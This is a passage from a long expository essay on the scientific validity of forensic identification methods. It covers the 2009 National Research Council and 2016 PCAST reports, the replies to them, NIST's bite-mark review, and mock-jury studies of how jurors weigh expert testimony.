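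A larger study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson et al., 2023), has since given similar figures. It tested 173 examiners and estimated false positive rates of 0.66 percent for bullets and 0.93 percent for cartridge cases. These rates include inconclusive answers in the total, so the same dispute applies to them.

### What examiners know about the case

Examiners in these studies saw only the samples. In casework they may also know that a suspect has confessed or that a colleague has already declared a match, and this can influence what they see. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, an FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon. A later review found that the FBI's examiners had worked backward from Mayfield's prints and begun to find features in the crime-scene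 print that were not there.

In 2006, Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had judged to match in a real case five years earlier. They led the examiners to believe that these were the prints from the Mayfield error, but told them to ignore that information. Four of the five no longer called the prints a match.

Five people are too few to measure the size of the effect, and it does not always appear. In a test by Langenburg and colleagues (2009), examiners given biasing information made no false matches in 69 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, while those given none made one in 43. But FBI scientists have found signs of backward reasoning in ordinary work. In more than 90 percent of the identifications they studied, examiners changed the features they had marked on the crime-scene print after seeing the suspect's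 print. PCAST therefore thinks error rates may be higher in casework than in the studies. Laboratories could check by adding test samples to examiners' normal work without telling them.

Knowing about a case may affect even DNA analysis when a sample contains DNA from several people and the analyst has to judge whose is present. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) used data from such a sample, taken in a gang rape case in Georgia. The original analysts, who knew about the case, had concluded that one suspect could not be excluded. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other examiners without telling them about the case. Only one agreed with the original analysts, while 12 excluded the suspect and four called the evidence inconclusive. Knowledge of the case may explain why the original analysts disagreed with most of the others.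 The 17 also disagreed among themselves, which such knowledge cannot explain because none of them had it.

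## Scientific reviews: the 2009 and 2016 reports and the replies to them

According to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), fingerprint examiners began to test their own accuracy after a National Research Council committee criticized them in 2009 for not having done so. The committee made the same criticism of bite-mark and hair comparison, but nobody in those fields responded with comparable tests. PCAST reached harsher conclusions in 2016, which prosecutors and examiners disputed for years.

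### How the 2009 committee worked

Congress ordered the study behind the 2009 report in a spending law of November 2005. Senators had noticed that the needs of DNA laboratories had been well studied, but those of other forensic laboratories hardly had. They wanted an independent committee that included crime laboratory staff, medical examiners, lawyers and other scientists. The National Academy of Sciences, a private society of scholars that advises the government, set one up through its research arm, the National Research Council. The Justice Department's research agency paid for it.

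Most of the senators' instructions were about resources and technology, such as how many qualified staff the laboratories needed and how police fingerprint databases could share data. The senators did not ask outright whether the methods worked, but their last instruction let the committee add issues of its own.

The committee had 17 members and was led by Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, and Constantine Gatsonis, a statistician at Brown University. The other members included two medical examiners, the director of Virginia's state forensic department, and professors of forensic science, chemistry and law. The National Research Council listed no member with a post in forensic dentistry.

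The committee met eight times between January 2007 and November 2008 and heard from people on several sides. The speakers included Peter Neufeld of the Innocence Project, Max Houck and Bruce Budowle, who had used DNA to recheck the FBI's hair comparisons, and Richard Bisbing, who co-wrote the 2004 defense of hair comparison. David Senn, a forensic dentist, spoke about bite marks in April 2007. His slides, *Forensic Odontology*, list the questions the committee had sent him, including what the scientific basis was for interpreting bite marks and what the major problems were.

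### What the committee found

The members decided early that they could not evaluate every method in detail, so they looked for problems that many methods shared. Their central conclusion was that only nuclear DNA analysis had been "rigorously shown" to connect evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty.

This statement concerned what researchers had demonstrated, and it set a high standard. Fingerprint examiners could still be usually right, as later tests found. The statement also applied only to claims that a sample came from one particular source. The National Research Council distinguished these from claims that put a sample into a category, and used hair as an example. An examiner using a microscope may reliably describe some characteristics of the person a hair came from, but may not be able to match the hair to that person.

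The committee was more critical of bite mark analysis. Forensic Resources' *National Academy of Sciences Report*, a web page for lawyers, summarizes the committee's concerns, which included distortion in skin, distorted photographs and changes over time in a suspect's teeth. The committee also noted that experts in controlled studies had given widely differing results and "a high percentage of false positive matches", as another Forensic Resources page shows.

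The committee thought bite marks might help exclude suspects. But according to a newspaper report in the National Academies' *Media Coverage*, nobody had shown the committee a scientific basis for identifying one person as the biter and ruling out everyone else. The committee had asked Senn about that basis, so the profession had a chance to supply it.

A prosecutor could still argue that the committee had not shown any particular method to be unreliable, because it had not evaluated each one in detail. PCAST later took up that evaluation.

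### Training, police control and the proposed institute

The committee attributed the lack of research partly to how examiners learned their work. It described a field with "apprentice-type training and a guild-like structure", in which each discipline had its own culture and standards. Few forensic scientists had much opportunity to publish research or attend conferences, and most jurisdictions did not require examiners to be certified or laboratories to be accredited.

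An apprenticeship works well if somebody can check the teacher's answers. An apprentice baker soon finds out whether the bread has risen. A trainee who learns bite-mark comparison from an experienced dentist learns to give the dentist's answers, and if these are wrong, getting better at reproducing them does not help.

The other reason was dependence on law enforcement. Police and prosecutors controlled many public laboratories, and the committee warned that examiners sometimes faced pressure to sacrifice proper methods for speed. Research money was scarce, and universities generally had to collaborate with law enforcement to get it. The committee thought this could discourage research on more basic questions. A scientist who wanted to find out whether a method worked might need help from the people who relied on it in court. The two federal bodies that did the most for the field, the FBI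 Laboratory and the National Institute of Justice, both belonged to the Department of Justice, which prosecutes federal crimes.

The committee made 13 recommendations. The first was for Congress to create an independent National Institute of Forensic Science, which would pay for research, set standards, and establish mandatory accreditation for laboratories and certification for examiners. The committee considered three existing homes for this work and rejected them all:

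- The National Science Foundation was good at supporting research but had few ties to forensic scientists.
- NIST, the standards agency, had only a modest forensic program and limited ties to the field.
- The Justice Department had a conflict of interest, because forensic science has to serve defendants as well as prosecutors.

Congress cannot directly run state laboratories, so the committee wanted the institute to offer states money to remove their laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors.

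Congress never created the institute. In 2013 the Justice Department, working with NIST, set up the National Commission on Forensic Science to advise the Attorney General. Its 32 members included 13 scientists, as well as judges, lawyers and forensic practitioners. The following year NIST established the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC) to develop standards for the field. These bodies did some of the work the committee had wanted done, but they belonged to agencies it had considered unsuitable to lead that work. The commission could only advise the Justice Department, which itself used the evidence in question.

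### PCAST's criteria and verdicts

In September 2015 President Obama asked PCAST what more scientists could do. Its members concluded that nobody had clearly explained what makes a forensic method scientifically valid, or applied such a standard to particular methods. Six of them formed a working group under Eric Lander, president of the Broad Institute, a research center run by Harvard and MIT. The group reviewed more than 2,000 papers, received over 70 responses to a public request for information, and consulted judges, lawyers and statisticians. It showed a draft to the Justice Department and NIST.

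PCAST's report was only a partly independent check on the 2009 committee's. Judge Edwards, who had led the committee, also helped lead PCAST's panel of advisers. Karen Kafadar served on the committee and the panel, and William Press, a member of PCAST's working group, had reviewed the committee's draft. But PCAST published its calculations and named the studies behind them, so readers do not have to rely on its members' agreement with the earlier committee.

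For an objective method, PCAST allows researchers to establish validity by testing each step separately. For a subjective method it requires black-box studies that meet several conditions:

- The studies include enough examiners and samples to estimate error rates, and the samples resemble those in real cases.
- Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with know the right answers.
- The researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance.
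- People with no stake in the result run or oversee the study.
- Other scientists can see the data.
- More than one group of researchers gets similar results.

PCAST applied its standards to six methods. It also examined the evidence that the Justice Department had cited for hair comparison, although it had not planned a full review of that method, and it returned to the subject in its 2017 addendum. The table lists PCAST's verdicts on foundational validity.

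| Method | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Valid | Researchers have tested each step and can estimate how rare a profile is |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Not valid when based on examiners' judgment; some software valid within limits | Most software tests covered a narrow range of mixtures |
| Bite marks | Far from valid | No properly designed study, and high error rates in the existing ones |
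| Fingerprints | Valid | Black-box studies exist, though false matches are more common than many jurors would expect |
| Firearms | Not yet valid | Only one properly designed study |
| Footwear, when matched to one particular shoe | Not valid | No black-box study |
| Microscopic hair comparison | Not valid | No study establishes examiners' accuracy |

Fingerprint comparison is subjective, but PCAST accepted it because researchers had tested it, so PCAST did not reject human judgment as such.

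Firearms comparison failed PCAST's review for a less serious reason than bite-mark analysis did. PCAST required at least two properly designed studies and found only one, by the Ames Laboratory. If one study had been enough, firearms comparison could have passed on the same evidence, but bite-mark analysis would still have failed. Researchers have since published another large firearms study.

PCAST recommended that NIST evaluate forensic methods every year, with advice from scientists outside the field. It asked the Attorney General to keep unvalidated methods out of federal prosecutions, and it asked judges to forbid claims such as "100 percent certainty". It called for research to turn fingerprint and firearms comparison into objective methods that computers could carry out. It advised the government not to spend much on trying to make bite-mark analysis valid, because it thought the effort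 was unlikely to succeed.

### Why PCAST would not accept experience in place of testing

The most disputed claim in PCAST's report was that experience, certification, professional consensus and stated confidence cannot replace measured accuracy. Many examiners had relied on these for their whole careers.

PCAST accepts that experience can qualify an expert for some kinds of testimony. A surgeon, for example, may be able to judge whether another doctor acted properly during an operation. But whether a bite mark identifies someone depends on how often other people's teeth would leave a similar mark, and on how often dentists misread such marks. Researchers have to measure both, because dentists seldom learn from casework whether they were right.

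Suppose two examiners each compare 100 pairs of samples from two different sources every year for 20 years. One wrongly declares a match once in 600 comparisons, and the other once in six. The first will make about three false matches and the second more than 300. If neither learns of these mistakes, both can honestly tell a jury that they have 20 years of experience and know of no errors.

A certificate would not help the jury choose between two experts unless the certifying body had tested both on realistic problems with known answers. PCAST notes that pseudoscientific fields also have professional societies, written protocols and codes of ethics. Agreement among practitioners is also weak evidence, since they may have learned the same mistaken belief from one another. PCAST says that bite-mark examiners' defense of their method "means little".

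Confidence is no better, and some professional rules are circular because they test an examiner's confidence by that same confidence. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners allows its members to say that two marks came from the same tool when the marks are in "sufficient agreement", which it defines as agreement so close that the examiner considers a different source a "practical impossibility". PCAST objected that this was circular. The FBI Laboratory's reply was also circular, because it defined a practical impossibility as the certainty that comes from sufficient agreement. PCAST found the same problem in a leading textbook on footwear, which allows an examiner to identify a shoe from a single mark if, in an experienced examiner's opinion, the mark would not occur on another shoe.

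Some examiners replied that doctors also act on experience when good studies are lacking. In its addendum, PCAST answered that doctors act for their patients' benefit and with their consent, while expert witnesses are legally required to use reliable methods. This explains why courts may demand more than patients do, but it does not show whether experience alone is reliable. A patient's consent does not make a doctor's untested hunch more likely to be correct. A better answer is that medicine has the same problem, and researchers deal with it by testing treatments.

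PCAST's argument does not prove that untested examiners are inaccurate, and PCAST says that experience helps an examiner use a valid method correctly. But a court cannot reliably tell from examiners' experience alone which of them are good, or whether any are.

### The claim that PCAST overlooked research

The Justice Department rejected the report as soon as it appeared. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the department "will not be adopting the recommendations", according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Amie Ely, who worked for a training institute for state attorneys general. Lynch thought the existing legal standards rested on sound science. The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016) also covered the refusal.

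The department said PCAST had left out "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet PCAST's own criteria, and that this discredited the report as a thorough evaluation. Such an omission would have been a serious failing, and the department could have proved it by naming the studies.

PCAST asked the Department of Justice, other agencies, practitioners and professional groups for any studies its report had missed. It received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already read. In late December 2016 the department told PCAST that it had no additional studies. PCAST's addendum of January 2017 left its original conclusions unchanged.

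In an unusually frank response on footwear, Lesley Hammer, a leading researcher in the field, confirmed that nobody had published a test of whether examiners could match a print to the right shoe from its accidental marks. She added that researchers at West Virginia University were working on the first one.

PCAST was answering critics of its own work, so readers might reasonably be cautious about its account of their replies. But anyone who knew of a good study could have publicized it without PCAST, and the department's failure to name one is hard to explain if there were many.

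### The charge of bias

Prosecutors also questioned PCAST's independence. The National District Attorneys Association (NDAA 2016) complained of "pervasive bias". It pointed out that PCAST wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run validation studies, yet some of PCAST's own members had a stake. Ely noted that Lander sat on the board of the Innocence Project, had testified for the defense in a well-known DNA case, and had published a newspaper article about flaws in forensic science a few months before PCAST began its work. Two of the judges who advised PCAST had also criticized how courts used forensic evidence.

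This is a fair complaint about appearances, and PCAST would have been more persuasive under a different chair. Lander did disclose his roles, all of which were unpaid. His views could have influenced which studies PCAST trusted or how strictly it applied its rules, but they cannot explain why bite-mark examiners had no good study to support their method. The same PCAST members approved fingerprint comparison, which prosecutors use far more often than bite marks. The district attorneys also had a stake, since the report threatened evidence they relied on.

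Ely raised a more technical objection to PCAST's advice to tell jurors that the false positive rate for fingerprints could be as high as 1 in 18. That figure came from the unpublished Miami-Dade study, and Ely noted that a second examiner had caught most of the study's false matches. If laboratories always have a second examiner check a match, the rate for one examiner may overstate the risk to a defendant. Researchers would have to test the two examiners together under normal working conditions to learn by how much.

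### Whether other kinds of evidence could be enough

Many forensic organizations told PCAST that black-box studies were useful but not essential. They mentioned research on how much features vary between people, training, and professional standards. According to PCAST, none of them described another way to establish how accurate a subjective method is. Research on variation can suggest that a method is worth developing. But even if no two people had identical teeth, dentists might still be unable to tell people apart by the bruises their bites leave.

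OSAC's fingerprint specialists agreed that black-box studies were necessary, but feared that these would take scarce research money away from work on objective methods. PCAST largely accepted this concern for fingerprints, where good black-box studies already existed. It added that practitioners of an untested subjective method could stop testifying about it and develop an objective one instead.

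The firearms specialists in OSAC disagreed more strongly, saying PCAST had ignored critical details in nine studies of their field. The two sides differed partly over whether tests with sets of samples resemble real work, and the much lower error rates in closed-set tests favor PCAST's position.

A dispute about software shows why PCAST insisted on testing even when a method looks mathematical. In a New York State murder case, two competing programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, gave different results on whether a DNA mixture contained a tiny contribution from the defendant. PCAST met the developers of both. John Buckleton, who worked on STRmix, agreed that such programs needed testing on different kinds of mixtures. Mark Perlin, the developer of TrueAllele, said testing was unnecessary because his program's mathematics made it impossible to implicate the wrong person.

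PCAST accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion, because a correct calculation can still give a wrong answer if it relies on a wrong assumption. A program has to make assumptions about how DNA behaves in the laboratory, such as how often part of a profile fails to show up. The judge excluded the evidence because of insufficient testing, and the defendant was later acquitted.

### The Justice Department's 2021 statement

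The Justice Department responded to PCAST again in January 2021, with a statement calling three of PCAST's basic claims incorrect. This time it did not claim that PCAST had overlooked studies. In a press release, *Justice Department Publishes Statement on 2016 President's Council of Advisors*, the department acknowledged that several courts had already cited PCAST when they limited what firearms examiners could say about the source of a bullet.

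It first denied that these methods belong to metrology, the science of measurement. Examiners compare features by eye, it said, and state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. The Innocence Project (2021) replied that this missed PCAST's point, and Temple Law School's *"Trumpian" Forensics* (2021) argued that changing the label did not weaken PCAST's principles. They were right. A home pregnancy test also gives a yes or a no, and its users still need to know how often it is wrong. If examiners measure nothing, counting their errors matters more, because outsiders have even less to check.

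The department's second argument was that PCAST had treated its criteria for a good study as all-or-nothing, although scientists recognize more than one way to validate a method. It also accused PCAST of breaking its own rules, and that accusation has some merit. PCAST wanted people with no stake in the outcome to conduct or oversee studies, yet it called the FBI's study of fingerprint examiners, which FBI scientists had helped to run, "an excellent example". Judges can reasonably treat PCAST's criteria as reasons to trust a study more or less, instead of discarding every study that fails one of them. That approach might help firearms examiners, who have several imperfect studies, but it would do little for bite-mark examiners, whose studies had weak designs and poor results.

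The third argument was that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case. This is true. In the Ames study, five of the 218 examiners made nearly all the false matches. But such variation is a reason for more testing, of individual witnesses as well as methods.

The Innocence Project asked the department to retract the statement immediately. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2021), a science advocacy group, challenged it that June. Temple Law School hoped the policy would change under President Biden, who had chosen Lander to lead the White House science office. The press release is still in the department's online archive.

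### The end of the commission and the work of NIST

By 2021 the Justice Department no longer had an outside commission to advise it. In April 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions had ended the National Commission on Forensic Science, according to news reports collected by the National Academies. Sessions had also rejected the 2009 committee's findings. He worried that examining the validity of evidence would force prosecutors to defend even "the most basic issues in a trial". Whether an expert's method works is one of those basic issues, which is a reason to settle it before the trial begins. In June 2017 scientific organizations again called for an independent national committee.

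NIST took on part of the work by starting a series of reviews of the scientific foundations of forensic methods, which it traces to the 2009 committee's call for research. PCAST had also wanted NIST to do this, because NIST does not prosecute anyone. The arrangement is much weaker than the institute the committee had proposed. NIST has no regulatory role in forensic science, so it can publish a finding that a method lacks support but cannot stop a laboratory from using the method or a prosecutor from calling a witness. In 2026 there was no national institute, and laboratories, prosecutors and individual judges still made those decisions.

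NIST released its draft review of bite-mark analysis in October 2022 and allowed 60 days for public comment. Sauerwein and colleagues published the final version in March 2023. They drew on a 2019 meeting of forensic dentists, statisticians, lawyers and other researchers, and kept the draft's main conclusion that the data support none of the method's three premises. They also found, as the draft had, that practitioners did not agree on how to interpret bite marks or how to improve the field.

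### The forensic dentists' answer

Three groups of forensic dentists published a joint reply in 2023, *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*. They were the dental section of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS), the American Board of Forensic Odontology, and the American Society of Forensic Odontology. They agreed with many of the details in NIST's review and acknowledged that DNA had proved some of their colleagues' past opinions wrong, but they thought the review's conclusions went too far.

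They said first that dentists had long ago stopped matching a bite mark to one person, so it made little sense to criticize them for failing to prove that teeth are unique. The profession's rules have changed. NIST explains that under the board's current guidelines, the strongest finding against a suspect is "not excluded", meaning that the suspect's teeth could have made the mark.

This removes the most extreme claims, but researchers still don't know how common particular dental features are, and the dentists agreed that they need to find out. Until they do, jurors who hear "not excluded" have to guess how many other people's teeth would fit the mark, as they did with hairs that were "consistent with" a defendant's.

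The dentists also said that the mistaken identifications dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and that critics were judging today's practitioners by old standards. Most of the known cases are that old, with exceptions such as Sheila Denton's, but this is partly because such errors take decades to come to light. To show that current practice is better, dentists would need to test people who follow the new guidelines. The reply instead cited the board's accreditation, which runs until 2028, and the annual updates to its manual. PCAST had said that professional practices of this kind could not establish accuracy.

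They had a better argument about exclusion. Ruling a person out can take less information than identifying one, because a single clear difference may be enough. If a wound shows a complete row of teeth and the suspect has none, a dentist can exclude the suspect without knowing how rare the pattern is. Exclusion can also protect innocent suspects, and the 2009 committee had thought bite marks might be useful for this.

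But most differences are less obvious, and skin can create false ones. In the experiment with dental stamps, some tooth widths in the marks were off by more than half, so a dentist could easily rule out the person who did the biting. NIST also found no adequate support for using bite marks to exclude people. The joint reply does not give a figure for how often dentists exclude the true biter, which is the error rate that matters here. Such a mistake could also harm an innocent person if police turned to them as a suspect instead.

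The dentists accused their critics of a double standard because lawyers who oppose bite-mark evidence also hire forensic dentists to help defendants. They noted that dentists had worked without pay to overturn Robert Lee Stinson's conviction. Much of this defense work does not depend on the method being valid. A dentist who cannot identify people from bite marks can still explain that a mark is too unclear to identify anyone. But the accusation is fair when a defense dentist claims that the marks prove the defendant innocent, because that claim needs the same kind of testing as a prosecution dentist's claim.

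Finally, the dentists said that NIST's reviewers lacked expertise. The reviewers had written that they were neither lawyers nor forensic dentists and might have missed some material. Dental knowledge could have helped them judge whether the studies' photographs were good enough, or whether participants had clear criteria for recognizing a bite. The AAFS reply suggests that poor results in those studies may have reflected inadequate training rather than a flaw in the method. That distinction would matter for designing a better course, but defendants still face testimony from dentists with their existing training.

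The main question was whether anyone had shown that dentists could do what they claimed. To answer it, the reviewers needed to understand how to design and interpret a test of accuracy. Specialist knowledge would still have been valuable if it had led them to research they had overlooked. The dentists had the draft, the final review and a public comment period, but their joint reply names no study showing that examiners can accurately link a bite mark to the person who made it.

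## Experiments and surveys: how jurors and judges weigh expert testimony

PCAST argued that experience and confidence cannot replace measured accuracy. Jurors may disagree, but real trials cannot show whether they do, because a jury hears each case only once and in one version. Researchers therefore run mock trials, in which they randomly assign people to versions of a case that differ in one detail, such as how sure the expert sounds. If people who got one version convict more often, that detail is probably the cause.

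Mock trials are better at isolating causes than at predicting what a real jury would do. In many, participants are paid less than a dollar to read a page of text alone online. The verdicts have no consequences for a real defendant, and most participants never discuss the case with anyone. The format can also affect their judgments. *Intimate partner rape*, a study of mock jurors, cites research in which people blamed a victim less when they watched the trial on video than when they read about it.

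Some common worries about mock trials are less serious than others. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* reports that researchers have found negligible differences between students and other adults, and that at most 15 percent of jurors changed their minds during deliberation.

### Experience and scientific testing

The experiments closest to PCAST's argument appeared in the same year as its report. In *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016), Jonathan Koehler, Michael Saks, N. J. Schweitzer and Dawn McQuiston varied whether anyone had scientifically tested the forensic method, how experienced the examiner was, and how sophisticated the technology was. Saks was not neutral, since he had filed a brief for the defense in the *Dean* bite-mark case.

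In the first experiment, participants read an online summary, about 700 words long, of either a sexual assault with a bite mark or an attempted murder with a fingerprint. According to results quoted in Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors*, they rated the evidence as stronger when the examiner was highly experienced or when the method had been tested. Experience also affected their judgments of guilt, but testing did not. Most participants voted to acquit in every version.

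The second experiment was much more realistic. The researchers filmed a fingerprint trial with a script of about 7,500 words, and groups of local adults watched it and deliberated. Experience again made the evidence seem stronger, but scientific testing made no difference this time. Sophisticated technology had no effect in either experiment.

The filmed trial may have shown no effect of testing because it involved only fingerprints. Jurors who already trust fingerprints may not change their minds when a lawyer points out that nobody has tested the method. The researchers suggested that people think fingerprint comparison works well when a skilled examiner does it, which would also explain why experience mattered so much. In the online experiment, testing had affected ratings of both the bite mark and the fingerprint.

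The filmed trial was part of a larger project that Schweitzer ran in Phoenix. According to Schweitzer's *Jurors' Judgments About Forensic Identification Evidence, Arizona, 2011-2014* (2021), the courts had called some participants for jury service and then rejected them, and a market research firm recruited the rest. They watched videos of 35 to 40 minutes. According to Luther's *Demystifying the Thoughts of a Juror during Expert Testimony*, the whole project included 32 videos and 876 jurors, in groups of six to eight.

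*Study of Juror Judgments*, an article by Martin and Moore (2018) for the National Institute of Justice, reports that the expert's experience did not change the verdicts these juries reached. The simulation shows that an impressive résumé makes a match look stronger, but not that it makes a conviction more likely.

It does not show the opposite either. The first experiment used eight of the 32 videos. If the researchers spread the jurors evenly, it had about 220 people in roughly 30 juries, with about 15 juries for each level of experience. If 5 of 15 juries convicted after hearing the novice and 8 of 15 after hearing the veteran, the effect would be large in real life, but chance alone could easily produce it in a sample this small.

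Deliberation may also have weakened any effect. It changed the verdicts of nearly one juror in five, almost all from guilty to not guilty.

Koehler and his colleagues had given the veteran several advantages at once, including in training, number of cases and court appearances. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, tried to separate the effects of such credentials. Across three studies, 1,853 mock jurors read about a murder in which an expert matched DNA on the victim's car door to the defendant. The expert had either a doctorate or a bachelor's degree and, in the first two studies, had either handled the evidence in person or only supervised the laboratory.

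Participants in the first study rated the expert with a doctorate as more of an expert, but the doctorate did not make them significantly more likely to convict. As in the Phoenix result, credentials improved how participants saw the witness without reliably changing the outcome. Whether the expert had handled the evidence also had no consistent influence on verdicts.

Only people's satisfaction with the expert's explanation predicted verdicts in all three studies. In the first study, each extra point on a seven-point satisfaction scale multiplied the odds of a guilty vote by 1.88, which would move a juror from an even chance of convicting to about 65 percent. Part of this link may run the other way, because someone who already thinks the defendant is guilty will probably like an explanation that supports that view. Gittings and colleagues therefore also varied the expert's confidence, clarity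 and fluency in the third study.

Participants had no way to check the explanation they were given, and a false explanation can still be satisfying. Jurors can therefore be misled by an explanation, even though responding to one seems better than responding to credentials.

Jurors are not always more persuaded by an expert who seems more knowledgeable. In *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015), 136 psychology students watched a five-minute video of a sentencing hearing in which an expert predicted that a murderer would be violent again. They noticed when the expert was more knowledgeable, rating that version 40 out of 50 and the other 36. Yet they were no more likely to agree with the more knowledgeable version, and they liked it less. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* found that people are less persuaded by an expert they dislike.

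### Whether jurors notice a flawed study

A juror who hears that scientists have tested a method still has to judge whether the test was any good. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) examined this by giving jury-eligible adults an expert's research in a sound version and three flawed ones. To see what the flaws were, suppose an expert reports that 60 percent of children gave false details after suggestive questioning:

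- Without a control group of children who faced neutral questions, nobody can tell whether the suggestive questions caused the errors.
- If the children who faced suggestive questions were also younger, their age might be the cause. This is a confound.
- If the interviewers knew which result the expert wanted, they might have steered the children toward it. This is experimenter bias.

The mock jurors noticed the missing control group but not the confound or the biased experimenter. The same pattern appeared in a later experiment in which 223 adults read about a child abuse trial. Oddly, when the defense expert's study lacked a control group, people who heard that it had been published rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty.

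A missing control group is probably the easiest of these flaws to see, because a juror only has to ask "compared with what?" Spotting the others takes more thought about how the researchers ran the study, as does spotting the flaw in the closed-set tests that made firearms examiners look so accurate. These experiments didn't test whether people notice a closed set, but people who miss a confound would probably miss that too.

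Lay people recognize some signs of quality. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave people short criminal cases in which a lawyer cited memory research that favored the suspect. The research had either about 10 participants or about 1,000. In the first study, lay people rated the reliability of the smaller research at 53 on a 100-point scale and the larger at 68. People with doctorates gave ratings that were further apart, at 43 and 70.

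People with doctorates trusted a replication, or an analysis that combined many studies, more than a single original study, but lay people did not. Neither group trusted researchers more for having registered their plans in advance.

None of this affected judgments of guilt. Lay people's average guilt ratings stayed near 50 whether the research had 10 participants or 1,000, and people with doctorates were no better at applying their judgment of the science to the case. Each of the four samples had only about 90 people, and Wiechert and colleagues warn that their brief written cases cannot show how jurors would vote at a trial. Still, the result matches the online experiment by Koehler and his colleagues, in which scientific testing improved ratings of the evidence but did not change judgments of guilt. Jurors may learn from being told about good science but fail to use it when judging guilt.

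### How the examiner words a match

The National Research Council worried in 2009 that words such as "match" could have a profound effect on jurors. Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, tested this with 1,252 people online, about half of them American and most of the rest Indian. All read that a masked man had robbed a store and that police had arrested someone nearby. One group heard nothing about fingerprints. Each of 15 others got a different statement from an examiner, often one taken from professional guidelines or a real trial. These are some of the average answers:

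| What the examiner said | Likelihood that the defendant was the robber (1 to 7) | Probability that he left his prints at the scene |
|---|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 3.16 | Not asked |
| The print "matched" the defendant's thumb | 4.54 | 64% |
| It came from him, and the chance of two people sharing a print is 1 in 10⁸⁶ | 4.57 | 67% |
| It came from him, but could possibly have come from someone else | 3.50 | 49% |
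| The defendant cannot be excluded | 3.56 | 50% |
| The comparison was inconclusive | 3.03 | 38% |
| The defendant is excluded | 3.06 | 42% |

Jurors gave almost no more weight to the absurd figure of 1 in 10⁸⁶, which a former FBI supervisor cited in a real hearing, than to the plain word "matched". This suggests that large numbers do not sway jurors much, but also that banning such numbers would do little to protect defendants, because jurors seem to read most of the same certainty into a simple match.

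In the study, 93 percent of participants, and 97 percent of the Americans, believed that each person's fingerprints are unique. People who believe this may think an examiner only has to look at two prints to tell whether they match.

However, participants trusted a match less than tests of examiners justify. After a plain match, they put the probability that the defendant had left his prints at about 64 percent. For someone who starts from a one-in-four chance and assumes that examiners recognize 92.5 percent of true matches, a match should raise the probability to about 88 percent with the Miami-Dade false positive rate of 1 in 24, and to more than 99 percent with the FBI study's rate of 1 in 604.

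Other researchers have found that wording matters more. Luther, who works for the biotechnology company Promega, reports that juries in Schweitzer's second Phoenix experiment convicted three times as often when the expert said the defendant was "definitely" the source as when the expert said the evidence was "consistent with" him. In *Communicating Forensic Science*, Schweitzer (2015) concluded that jurors relied heavily on an expert's experience and claimed certainty.

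Jurors seem to notice whether an expert names the defendant as the source, but not how emphatically the expert does so, which helps reconcile the two results. Garrett and Mitchell's plain and boastful examiners both said that the print was the defendant's. Schweitzer's "consistent with" is a weaker claim, and so is "cannot be excluded", which persuaded Garrett and Mitchell's participants much less than a match did.

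Wording that experts consider weaker does not always sound weaker to laypeople. Garrett and Mitchell describe a 2008 experiment by McQuiston-Surrett and Saks in which a dentist testified about a bite mark. Participants gave more weight to "matched" and "consistent with" than to "probable" and "reasonable scientific certainty", although experts regard the last two as stronger. Laypeople may hear "probable" as an admission of doubt and "consistent with" as confirmation.

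The same pair tested hair evidence in 2009. People were more certain that the defendant had left the hair when the examiner called it a match, or "similar in all microscopic characteristics", than when the examiner gave the probability that a random person's hair would look the same. But Koehler found no such difference for shoeprints in 2011, so whether words persuade people more than numbers may depend on the type of evidence or on the numbers used.

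The Justice Department now has guidelines on what its examiners may say, and researchers at Florida International University tested whether mock jurors reacted when an expert violated these guidelines. Springer, a research assistant at the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, reports that the jurors were not sensitive to the quality of the evidence or to the differences in language. Such guidelines can still stop an expert from misleading a jury, but they can't depend on jurors to notice violations.

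### Admitting that an error is possible

In Garrett and Mitchell's first study, an examiner who conceded that the print could have come from someone else barely helped the prosecution. The defendant's rating was not significantly higher than when nobody mentioned fingerprints. However, participants had heard only that the print was somewhere in the store, and some pointed out that the defendant might have shopped there.

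In their second study, with 689 Americans, the researchers put the print on the robber's gun. In one version, the examiner said that he had never made a mistake and that the chance that someone else had left the print was "infinitesimal". In the other, he said that examiners do make mistakes, according to recent studies, and that the print might not be the defendant's. Participants' average rating of guilt on the seven-point scale was 5.41 in the first version and 4.91 in the second. They put the probability that the defendant had left the print at 76 percent in the first version and 68 percent in the second.

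In the second study, the concession no longer eliminated the effect of the fingerprint evidence. Even the least persuasive version of the testimony raised ratings well above the 3.30 that people gave without any fingerprint. Because every examiner said something about error, the second study alone cannot show whether the boast raised ratings or the concession lowered them. It is more likely that the concession lowered them, because boasts had added little in the first study.

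Some participants also heard a careful description of the steps in comparing fingerprints. It included no information about how accurate examiners are, but it seemed to offset part of the concession's effect. Garrett and Mitchell report this as a finding in their summary, although the statistical evidence was weak and the result could have been due to chance.

In Schweitzer's third experiment, jurors gave bite mark evidence less weight when the expert conceded that errors were possible. But according to Martin and Moore, they found fingerprint analysis more credible after the same concession. Schweitzer thought this might reflect what jurors already believed about the two methods.

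The kind of concession may also matter. Schweitzer's expert admitted that forensic identifications in general may be wrong, which can seem candid, whereas Garrett and Mitchell's examiner said that the defendant in the case might not be the source. Schweitzer concluded that jurors overall were insensitive to evidence that a technique produces errors. But if a concession hurts one method and helps another, averaging across both could hide substantial sensitivity.

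### Error rates and test scores

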